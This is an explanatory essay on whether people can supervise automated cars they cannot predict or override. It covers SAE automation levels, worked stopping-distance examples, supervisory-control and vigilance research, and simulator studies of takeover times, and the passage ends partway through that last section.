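# Can a human supervise an automated driving system they cannot predict or override?

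## Who supervises an automated car, and what the job consists of

Software in an automated car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches of a trip, but most of these cars still depend on a person to catch the software's mistakes. That person is usually the driver. In a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself), it may be an employee in the cabin or someone at a desk many kilometres away. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, meaning that a machine does the task continuously while a person watches, sets goals and intervenes when necessary. Both the idea and the doubts about it are older than automated cars.

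### Who must notice, and who must act

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Engineers mostly cite it as *J3016*. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Supervision matters most at Levels 2, 3 and 4, which are easiest to tell apart by who must notice trouble and who must act on it.

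At Level 2, or partial automation, the car keeps its lane and its distance, but its software does only part of the detecting and responding to objects and events. The driver must therefore watch the road all the time and correct the car when needed, whether or not a warning sounds. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website NewlyPossible, states that "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

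At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does the whole driving task under set conditions, and the driver may look away. The system must notice when it reaches a limit and issue a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume driving. SAE International requires only that the car can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the signal. The United Nations regulation for such systems sets a minimum of ten seconds, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). The Level 3 driver must also respond to failures of the vehicle itself, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. A burst tyre would be an example, and it may happen without a takeover request.

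At Level 4 (high automation), the car does both. If it cannot go on, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a safe stop, for example on the hard shoulder or, less ideally, in its own lane. A Level 3 car may also do this when there is a free shoulder beside it, but SAE International reserves Level 4 for systems that can do it whenever necessary.

Each feature below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in the United States in late 2023, had a narrow domain. It was limited to heavy traffic, in daylight, on particular freeways in California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024), and to a top speed of 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Hua and colleagues.

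A level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so a driver can be on duty, off duty and on duty again within a single trip. It describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. "Level 2" therefore identifies who has the duty to watch, without showing that anyone can perform it.

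### What is on sale in late 2026

Almost all the driving automation that a private buyer can get is Level 2. In the United States, this includes GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name requires the driver's eyes on the road at all times, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Mercedes-Benz is about to join them with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a system for address-to-address trips. Early access starts in some Californian cities in December, Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, calls it "Level 2++", but SAE has no such level, and the driver has the same duty as in any other Level 2 system. In China, where advertisers used labels as high as "L2.9",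 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official cited in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

By contrast, two carmakers have withdrawn Level 3 systems. BMW dropped its system from the 7 Series in spring 2026 because of limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports. Mercedes-Benz had already taken Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and it dropped the American version too, starting with the 2026 S-Class, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*. In China the ministry approved two Level 3 models in December 2025. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that Level 3 driving is limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing for one, a Changan saloon, and to 80 km/h on three routes in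 Beijing for the other, an Arcfox. The Arcfox runs in a pilot fleet, which had covered just over 150,000 km by mid-October, Xinhua reports. That is a short distance for judging safety. Volkswagen also has a Chinese permit, but it covers only testing, not sales, according to Lambert (2026), *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. Ford and GM both plan to start selling Level 3 in 2028.

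No company sells a Level 4 car to the public as an ordinary consumer vehicle. People ride in Level 4 cars as passengers, in robotaxis run by Waymo in the United States or Baidu's Apollo Go in China, the two services that Hua and colleagues name as leaders.

Carmakers have for now mostly retreated from Level 3 systems, which are supposed to warn the driver to take over, and are selling increasingly capable Level 2 systems, which drivers can't count on for a warning. Cost is part of the reason. S&P Global Mobility (2026), a market analyst, says BMW's new Level 2 package, which allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, costs a fraction of the price of the Level 3 system BMW gave up, which worked only up to 60 km/h.

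### Four people and their controls

The driver who supervises a Level 2 car has the wheel, brake and accelerator within reach, and the system must switch off as soon as the driver wants it to. For most of the trip, however, the driver has no need to use these controls.

A Level 3 driver sits in the same seat with the same controls, but is on call. The driver may be looking at or handling something else, and may not have checked the traffic for several minutes. They must stay receptive to a takeover request, respond to it in good time, and decide whether to drive on or stop. Designers assume the driver is alert and understands the system, but Hua and colleagues collected studies in which people slept, left the driver's seat or drove under the influence.

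The safety monitor is an employee who rides in an automated vehicle to intervene if necessary. SAE International calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) includes advice on training one. Both carmakers and robotaxi companies use safety monitors. In March 2026, GM sent 200 test cars onto highways in California and Michigan, each with a test driver who could take control. Jalopnik's *GM Is Testing Eyes-Free Driving In Michigan And California* (2026) raises the reasonable question of how a company can test eyes-off driving with someone whose entire job is to watch the road. A monitor behind the wheel has a driver's controls, but one in the passenger seat has only the controls the company has provided there, which may be far more limited.

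"Remote operator" covers two different jobs. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers it and controls its speed over a network. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while its software keeps driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines assistance as "event-driven", so the person need not be watching until something prompts the contact, and the definition excludes any driving, even in an emergency. The usual purpose of assistance is to get a stuck car moving again without the cost and delay of sending somebody out to it, as AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, a British study of the remote operator's role, found that companies and standards use these terms inconsistently, so a promise that "a human can step in" may mean that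 a person can drive the car remotely or only that a person can make suggestions.

### A stopped car, step by step

Supervising an automated car involves at least five steps: watching the road and the system, noticing that something is wrong, judging whether the system will handle it, acting, and then stabilising the car. The ordinary motorway episode below shows how these steps fit together, using illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

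A Level 2 car follows another at 108 km/h, which is 30 metres per second. The car in front, 45 metres ahead, changes lane and reveals a vehicle standing still, 120 metres from the Level 2 car. At constant speed the collision is 4 seconds away. But the driver does not have 4 seconds. With hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres

to stop, so braking must begin within the first 64 metres, or about 2.1 seconds. That is the time budget: the time between the first visible sign of trouble (or a takeover request, if there is one) and the moment when a crash can no longer be avoided. Some authors measure it differently. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, count up to the impending crash, which would give the full 4 seconds here, and anyone comparing figures from different studies has to check which clock the researchers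 used.

The first step is watching, and a driver who is looking at a phone when the lane clears may use up the 2.1 seconds before the second step, noticing, begins. Noticing is quick for a driver whose eyes are on the road. The third step, deciding whether to intervene, is harder for a supervisor than for a person driving by hand, who simply brakes on seeing a stationary vehicle ahead. A supervisor must also consider that the car may be about to brake by itself, as it has done many times before. At first, a car that is going to brake and a car that has not detected the obstacle may feel exactly the same from the driver's seat. If the driver waits one second to find out, 1.1 seconds are left to get a foot onto the pedal.

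Acting late still helps. A driver who starts to brake 3 seconds after the obstacle appears will hit it, but at about 74 km/h instead of 108. As the last step, a driver who swerves has to straighten the car before it reaches the next lane, and one who stops has to think about the traffic behind.

A safety monitor behind the wheel has the same time and distance to react to the stopped vehicle as the Level 2 driver. A Level 3 driver can hardly help, because at this speed the car travels 300 metres during a ten-second takeover request, and the obstacle is 120 metres away. The car has to brake by itself, so the UN regulation makes emergency manoeuvres part of the system's job. Takeover requests suit problems that sensors can detect early or that are no longer urgent. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam system that comes upon a crash scene and hands over to the driver, who steers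 around it. A remote assistant will most likely be called because the car has already stopped or hit something.

A crash in China's Jiangxi Province in October 2025 followed much the same pattern. A Changan car in assisted-driving mode failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane and hit it from behind, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. Even so, the car could not have warned the driver about a trailer it had not detected. This is a silent failure, one that the system does not detect or announce, so the human must notice it unaided.

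### How prediction and override fail

Whether a human can supervise an automated driving system depends on the person, the controls and the failure. The person must be able to notice the failure, judge it and act within the time budget, and the action must have an effect. Prediction mostly helps with noticing and judging. For this, the person only needs to know, before it matters, which situations the car will handle and which it won't, not each movement of the wheel. An override is a human action that changes or stops what the system is doing in time to affect the outcome.

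People can fail to predict a system because they do not know its limits. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how drivers build a mental model from a few encounters with a system, generalise from it, and may conclude that the system can do more than it can. Some truck drivers used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3, and their attention lapsed. Even someone who has read the manual cannot always see the limits easily. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been examining nine crashes of Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. It found that the system did not detect the poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. A driver who relied on those alerts would have been warned too late. NHTSA has not concluded that there is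 a defect.

Prediction can also fail because the software changes. Manufacturers send updates over the air, sometimes monthly, so a driver who has learned by experience where the car needs help may have learned this from a version the car no longer runs. An update that removes some failures can make the remaining ones harder to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that in road tests, engineers correct the dangerous behaviour that safety drivers detect and report, so over time the dangerous behaviour that remains tends to be harder for drivers to detect.

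The driver may be unable to see what causes the system's behavior. The driver sees the road and, at best, a simplified display of what the software has detected. Land Line reports that in several of the NHTSA crashes, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The road may look normal when that happens. The driver then experiences an automation surprise, an action or a failure to act that the user did not expect.

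A supervisor may be unable to override the system because they lack the controls or the time. A remote assistant may see on a screen that a car is heading for a barrier but cannot steer it. Drivers have the controls, so their more common problem is a lack of time. In the motorway example, braking after 2.1 seconds is too late to avoid the crash.

The remaining obstacle is authority, because designers may deliberately withhold the power to override. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to block a human takeover "in order to reduce crash risk". A startled passenger who grabs the wheel during an emergency stop could well make things worse. Authority can also be limited in less visible ways. An employer's rules may restrict when a safety monitor can intervene, and the driving software does not have to follow a remote assistant's advice.

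## Theory: why a supervisor needs prediction and override

Engineers and psychologists were studying how people supervise automatic machines decades before anyone sold a car that steered itself. They worked mostly on power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, so not all of their findings apply to a driver on a motorway. But they explained why supervisors so often notice trouble late, or notice it and can do little about it.

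### Control by delegation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish supervisory control as a subject of research. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to the way a manager gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer also "closes the loop", meaning it acts, senses the result and corrects itself without waiting for the person. A Level 2 car does this constantly as it holds its lane.

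The supervisor's work is a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. For a driver, this means choosing a route, setting a speed, watching, braking or steering if the car makes a mistake, and remembering where that happened. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other quickly, while learning affects planning only after a long delay.

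Sheridan and Hennessy regard the ability to predict the consequences of an action as fundamental to control, whether the action comes from the person or the machine. Their simplest example of an override is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button. This works because the operator knows that the door is about to close and has a button that reverses it. An operator who didn't know when the door would close would have to hold the button down all the time or risk pressing it too late.

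Trust affects how closely people supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators with too little trust spend their time checking details and eventually prefer to do the job themselves. Operators can also trust too much, as in an experiment the paper cites where novices were willing to hand a task to a computer despite clear evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy expect trust to become more accurate over time if the system gives reasonable feedback. A Level 2 car gives rather lopsided feedback, because a driver may see it brake correctly hundreds of times before seeing it fail once.

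### What automation leaves to the person

The analogy assumes that the manager is competent. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what automation does to that competence. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

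Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to do and when. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from the corrections. Similarly, a driver who is out of practice swerves too far and then steers back too hard.

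The person also needs to know what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Drivers need much less time, but they still need to know, for example, whether there is a car in the next lane before they swerve.

Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible" because the monitor's attention fails, and because the company installed the computer to do the job better than the person now asked to check it. If the computer decides faster and takes more into account, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable. This second reason applies only partly to cars, since most drivers know what acceptable driving looks like and can see the road for themselves. But they cannot check a decision before it affects the car's movement.

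Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. A lane-keeping system, for example, could hide a slowly deflating tyre by steering against its pull. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Bainbridge's advice on speed matters most for driving. If a process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, manual shutdown is fine. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she says only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

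By this standard, a stationary vehicle that appears suddenly on a motorway calls for an automatic response, but a queue visible from half a kilometre away does not. *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, so it can't be used to estimate how many driving hazards are of each kind.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training that person. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, and argue that these can also worsen the problem they are supposed to solve.

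### Watching for something that rarely happens

The longer people watch for rare signals, the more slowly they respond and the more signals they miss. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Research on it began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Later researchers confirmed the general pattern many times. Bainbridge, drawing on Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on something for only about half an hour when very little happens.

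Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. The leading explanation, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is that watching is hard mental work and gradually drains a limited supply of attention. The main alternative is that the task is too dull to hold attention, which drifts to unrelated thoughts. Breaks should help if attention runs out, but a person whose attention drifts probably needs more to do. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) focuses on cases where partial automation on a monotonous motorway demands so little of drivers that they stop responding well to threats.

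According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with a very reliable system come to underestimate the chance that it will fail, and so rely on it uncritically. The paper distinguishes this complacency from the effects of time on task. Even a well-rested driver can be complacent five minutes into a trip.

The half-hour limit may not apply directly to driving, because a driver has more to look at than someone watching a radar screen. Bainbridge still offers a reason to expect some decline. Operators who control a process by hand notice abnormal changes in the things they have to look at to do the job, but may be poor at noticing other changes. A driver has to look at the road to steer by hand, but can look away while supervising, even though they shouldn't. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness*, one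 study of four cars found a deeper vigilance decrement in Level 2 mode than in manual driving.

Automation can still make driving safer even if drivers become worse at catching its failures. If a car's software fails a tenth as often after an improvement, and its driver misses twice the share of failures, the number of missed failures still falls by four-fifths. But the driver contributes less to safety than before, and a safety case that assumes constant human attention will be wrong.

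### Surprise in the cockpit

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, but even they can lose track of what their automation is doing. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, working with Charles Billings, studied the automation surprises that result. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how these surprises happen.

The problem starts when a pilot makes an erroneous input, or the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic or the conditions it senses. The crew are now wrong about what the system will do, but the aircraft may still be flying as expected. The displays may contain the relevant information, but crews generally notice the problem only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. They can't start to recover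 until then, and they may not have enough time left.

Surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction just beforehand, the user only partly understands how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A Level 2 car can easily meet all three conditions. It may also leave less room for recovery, because a driver who discovers the misunderstanding when the car fails to slow down has already lost some of the distance needed to stop.

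Woods and Sarter base their account on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with people in the industry. They found that these breakdowns occurred in simulators and occasionally in service, where most had no serious consequences but a small number contributed to accidents. They give much of the credit for the lack of serious consequences to pilots' expertise, including the habit of avoiding troublesome features. They heard from training managers that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." To follow that advice, a pilot must recognise in time that the automation is about to do the wrong thing.

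They blame poor coordination between people and machines, rather than "human error" or "over-automation". If they are right, how well a user can predict a system depends on its design as much as on the user, and better feedback could prevent some surprises that more training would not.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of supervision and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The examples in the right-hand column apply these conditions to driving.

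| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How a supervisor might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that makes a real difference to the risk | A remote assistant sees a barrier ahead but has no brake |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and what to do about it | A driver does not know that the car has failed to detect a lorry |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | A driver has fallen asleep, or cannot stop their mind from wandering |
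| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, with proper regard for other interests | A safety monitor holds back to avoid writing a report |

The ability to override a system is causal power. The ability to predict it is a large part of epistemic access, though the supervisor must also know the state of the road and what an intervention will do. The research on vigilance belongs mainly under self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot keep paying attention. They do not treat this as a moral failing, and hiring more conscientious people won't necessarily solve it.

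Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A working brake pedal is a real option in general, but it may be useless in an emergency that gives the driver a fifth of a second to press it.

They hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, but caution against reading this as a legal definition. So a driver who could not have known about a failure, or could not have acted in time, is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the crash. People in that position seem to feel similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

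The definition's weak point, at least for an engineer, is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, since an admissions officer and a robot operator need different amounts of knowledge and power. They note that time pressure can undermine both. "Sufficient" can be defined more exactly for a moving car.

### The time condition

For an intervention to prevent a crash, the following must hold:

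noticing + judging + acting + manoeuvring < time available

Here the time available is the time until the car would collide if it kept its speed, so it equals the time budget plus the time for the manoeuvre.

In this example, a car is travelling at 33.4 metres per second (120 km/h, or 74.7 mph) towards a stationary vehicle. An attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice the vehicle, judge the situation and get a foot onto the brake, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. These figures are assumptions, and measured takeover times vary widely.

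Reaction: 33.4 × 1.5 ≈ 50 metres

Braking: 33.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 80 metres

Total: about 130 metres, or 3.9 seconds of travel at the original speed

Now suppose the driver sees the obstacle just as quickly but, quite reasonably, waits one more second to see whether the car will brake. The car travels another 33.4 metres in that second, so the driver needs about 163 metres to stop. If only 130 metres are available, which is just enough to stop without the delay, the car hits the obstacle at about 78 km/h, a very serious crash.

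The car's behaviour may not settle that doubt in time. Software that reacted instantly could wait until the obstacle was 80 metres away and still stop, but the driver has to start reacting at 130 metres. In the 50 metres between, a car that has not braked may still be working properly, so a driver who waits for proof that it has failed will react too late to stop.

Why not simply brake every time, then? Let *p* be the probability that the car will fail to deal with a hazard, *L* the harm if the driver waits and it does fail, and *c* the cost of braking when there was no need. Braking at once makes sense when

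*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

A driver who can't tell which hazards the car will handle can use only the average value of *p*. If *L* and *c* are also about the same each time, the rule gives the same result every time, either to intervene or to wait. Suppose the car fails once in a thousand encounters. A driver who always intervenes brakes needlessly 999 times for every necessary intervention, risks being hit from behind, and is more or less driving by hand again. If the driver always waits, the 999 successes reinforce the habit of waiting, and the driver also waits when the car fails.

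Even rough predictions help a great deal. Suppose 90% of failures happen in a recognisable 10% of encounters, such as when a car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. A driver who knows this can catch 90% of the failures by intervening in only that 10% of encounters.

Consistent timing can help too. If the car always starts to slow down 200 metres from an obstacle, and the driver knows this, the absence of braking at 190 metres is a warning. The driver then has 60 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to spare. A car that sometimes brakes early and sometimes late provides no such warning, even if it always stops.

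Prediction and override are hard to separate because a driver who cannot predict what the car will do may not use a working brake in time. Even drivers who are watching don't always judge correctly whether the car will respond. On a test track, some saw the obstacle and still expected the car to deal with it.

### The driving instructor

One objection is that driving instructors already supervise unpredictable drivers. An instructor cannot foresee each movement a learner will make with the wheel, yet most lessons end without a crash. If people can supervise learners, they might also be able to supervise an automated driving system they cannot predict.

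The objection is right that supervisors do not need to predict every action, and Sterz and colleagues say that a supervisor's knowledge need not be perfect. But an instructor has several advantages that make up for being unable to predict some actions.

An instructor's car often has a second brake pedal, so the instructor can stop the car without reaching across. Early lessons are also at low speed. At 48 km/h (30 mph), with the same assumptions as before, the car needs about 33 metres to stop, or 46 if the instructor hesitates for a second. The instructor can choose quiet roads, where there is usually more room than that. A needless touch of the brake does little harm and the learner expects it, so *c* in the rule above is small, and the instructor can intervene whenever in doubt.

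Learners also make familiar mistakes, such as braking late, drifting towards parked cars and misjudging gaps, and an instructor who has taught fifty of them knows roughly when to expect each one. The instructor can see from the learner's head that they have not looked right before pulling out. Learners make mistakes often enough to keep the instructor alert. Bainbridge similarly notes that operators of plants with frequent alarms get a lot of practice in their normal work.

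These advantages carry over to some automated cars. A trained safety monitor with a brake pedal, in a slow prototype on a quiet route, is in much the same position as an instructor, particularly if the engineers have explained where the prototype tends to fail. The comparison does not hold if the monitor has no brake pedal, or for a mature Level 2 system on a motorway, which is fast, rarely fails and may fail in ways no human driver would. Unlike a learner, such a system may drive into the back of a lorry in good light because it failed to register the lorry as an object, and its behaviour may change overnight after a software update.

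Instructors eventually take learners onto fast roads, but by then they have watched the learners become more competent, and they can still ask them what they are about to do.

### Control from a distance

So far, control has meant something that the person in the seat does, which some philosophers think is too narrow. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics thought that having an operator somewhere in the process was not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the operator may have little information and little time, and may be inclined to accept whatever the machine proposes. Level 2 drivers have the same problems.

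Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed the idea into a philosophical theory with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) applies this to cars at several levels, from moral reasons such as respecting the rules, to the reason for the trip, to how the driver wants to change lane. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should make one the driver would consider smooth.

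The second condition, tracing, is that there must be at least one person to whom we can trace responsibility for what the system does. According to the original wording, quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, that person must have "a proper moral understanding" of the system and may be someone who designs it or interacts with it. An engineer can therefore satisfy the condition when the driver cannot.

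*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on how well a machine's behaviour matches people's reasons and changes with them, rather than on a causal connection between a person and the machine, as in the usual engineering view. A car that reliably stops for pedestrians could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody touching the brake. Having a driver might not be enough if the driver can't keep up with the car.

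Regulators can build on this idea. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts "hands on the wheel" control, which relies on a driver, safety driver or remote operator, with control by design, which relies on measures such as software testing, permits and data recorders. Control by design lets institutions provide some of the control that the person in the seat can't.

However, distant control cannot stop a particular crash. The engineer who chose the braking software a year ago and the official who approved the car do not see the lorry. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they have causal power over a whole class of crashes, but not over this one once it has begun. Defenders of the theory can reply that power over a whole class is worth more, because one good software change may prevent a thousand crashes while an alert driver prevents one. That reply is strong when the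 software works. It is much weaker in a silent failure, because tracking has failed as well. The car is not responding to the most important reason anyone has at that moment, which is the need to avoid the lorry.

Tracing still matters after such a failure. If a company knew that drivers would not have time to correct its car, the theory gives a reason to hold the company's designers and managers responsible, rather than the person in the driver's seat. Sterz and colleagues also allow for shared responsibility if both the supervisor and the company had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

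Establishing whether a given car meets these conditions is harder. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes a lack of methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful control. To address this, it combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour in a driving simulator. A driver may feel in control without being able to stop the car in time, so the questionnaires cannot replace the measurements.

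## Experiments on handovers the car asks for

When a car asks the driver to take over, the system has already detected a problem, so the driver does not have to discover it. The driver still has to look up, work out what is happening, take the controls and steady the car. Psychologists and engineers have measured this handover in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

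### The standard experiment

A volunteer sits in a simulator, which may be a desk with a few monitors or a complete car body on a moving platform. The automation drives while the volunteer reads, watches a film or plays a game on a phone. Then a tone sounds and the volunteer has to take over, perhaps because a crashed car blocks the lane or the lane markings run out.

The researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control action. Many count an action as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel. They then compare the takeover time with the time budget. When there is an obstacle, the budget usually runs until the car would hit it, so it includes the seconds needed to brake or swerve.

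They also measure how well the driver took over, but with much less agreement on how. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators of a takeover's outcome, ranging from sideways acceleration to the driver's own rating of the workload. One team might rate a takeover well because the driver stayed well clear of the obstacle, while another might rate it poorly because the driver braked abruptly to do so.

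### How fast people take over

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry.

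To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in the experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| A task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |
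| A request with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for traffic and sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

Zhang and colleagues explain the first row with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A longer time budget should not make drivers less capable, but it lets them check the mirrors and shift into a better seating position before touching the controls. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. Drivers who take over slowly may therefore be acting carefully, while those who do so quickly may be alarmed. An experiment cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found that drivers reacted fastest with three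 seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

A handheld phone causes a more straightforward delay, because the driver has to put it down and move an arm to the wheel. This can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. They found that tasks occupying only the ears or the mind had no significant effect on average takeover time. They also found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of around seventy. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by being more cautious.

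The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too optimistic for real driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, which means that many of the takeovers were not the participant's first. A driver whose car rarely asks for help might go months between requests, and would respond more like a participant at the first takeover than at the second.

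### Why the slow responses matter most

The average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers would respond too late. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer.

The shape of that distribution greatly affects how many drivers take over late. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 1 takeover in 1,000 would last longer than ten seconds. On a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, with the same average and standard deviation, about 12 in 1,000 would. An experiment with 20 participants, a common size in this field, is too small to show which curve is right, because it would most likely include no driver that slow.

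Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average, which makes it look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues point out that real crashes may come from extreme cases that occur in fewer than one takeover in 100,000, such as when the driver is asleep. They warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a generally safe time budget.

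In their data, conditions with a longer average response time also tended to have a wider spread (the correlation was 0.82), so holding a phone probably slows the typical response and produces more very late ones.

Other researchers have been more willing to recommend a time budget. In the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. But in eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. An experiment that compares only four and seven seconds can't show that seven is enough, even if drivers do better with it.

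Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average remainder of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. So most of the recommended time is for what the driver does after first touching the controls. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a suitable buffer. They also think a budget can be too long, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Their proposal depends on predicting slow responses, which is harder than predicting typical ones. They describe the evidence for using cameras or heart-rate sensors to do this as still emerging.

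### After the first touch of the wheel

Turning the wheel by two degrees shows only that the driver has begun to take over. Gruden and colleagues examined what happens next in 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers. The drivers played a number puzzle on a phone while the car drove through a city, and the car generally gave them five seconds' warning. The researchers observed each takeover for a little over twelve seconds. For each measure, such as steering or speed, they looked for the point after which it no longer changed significantly during that period.

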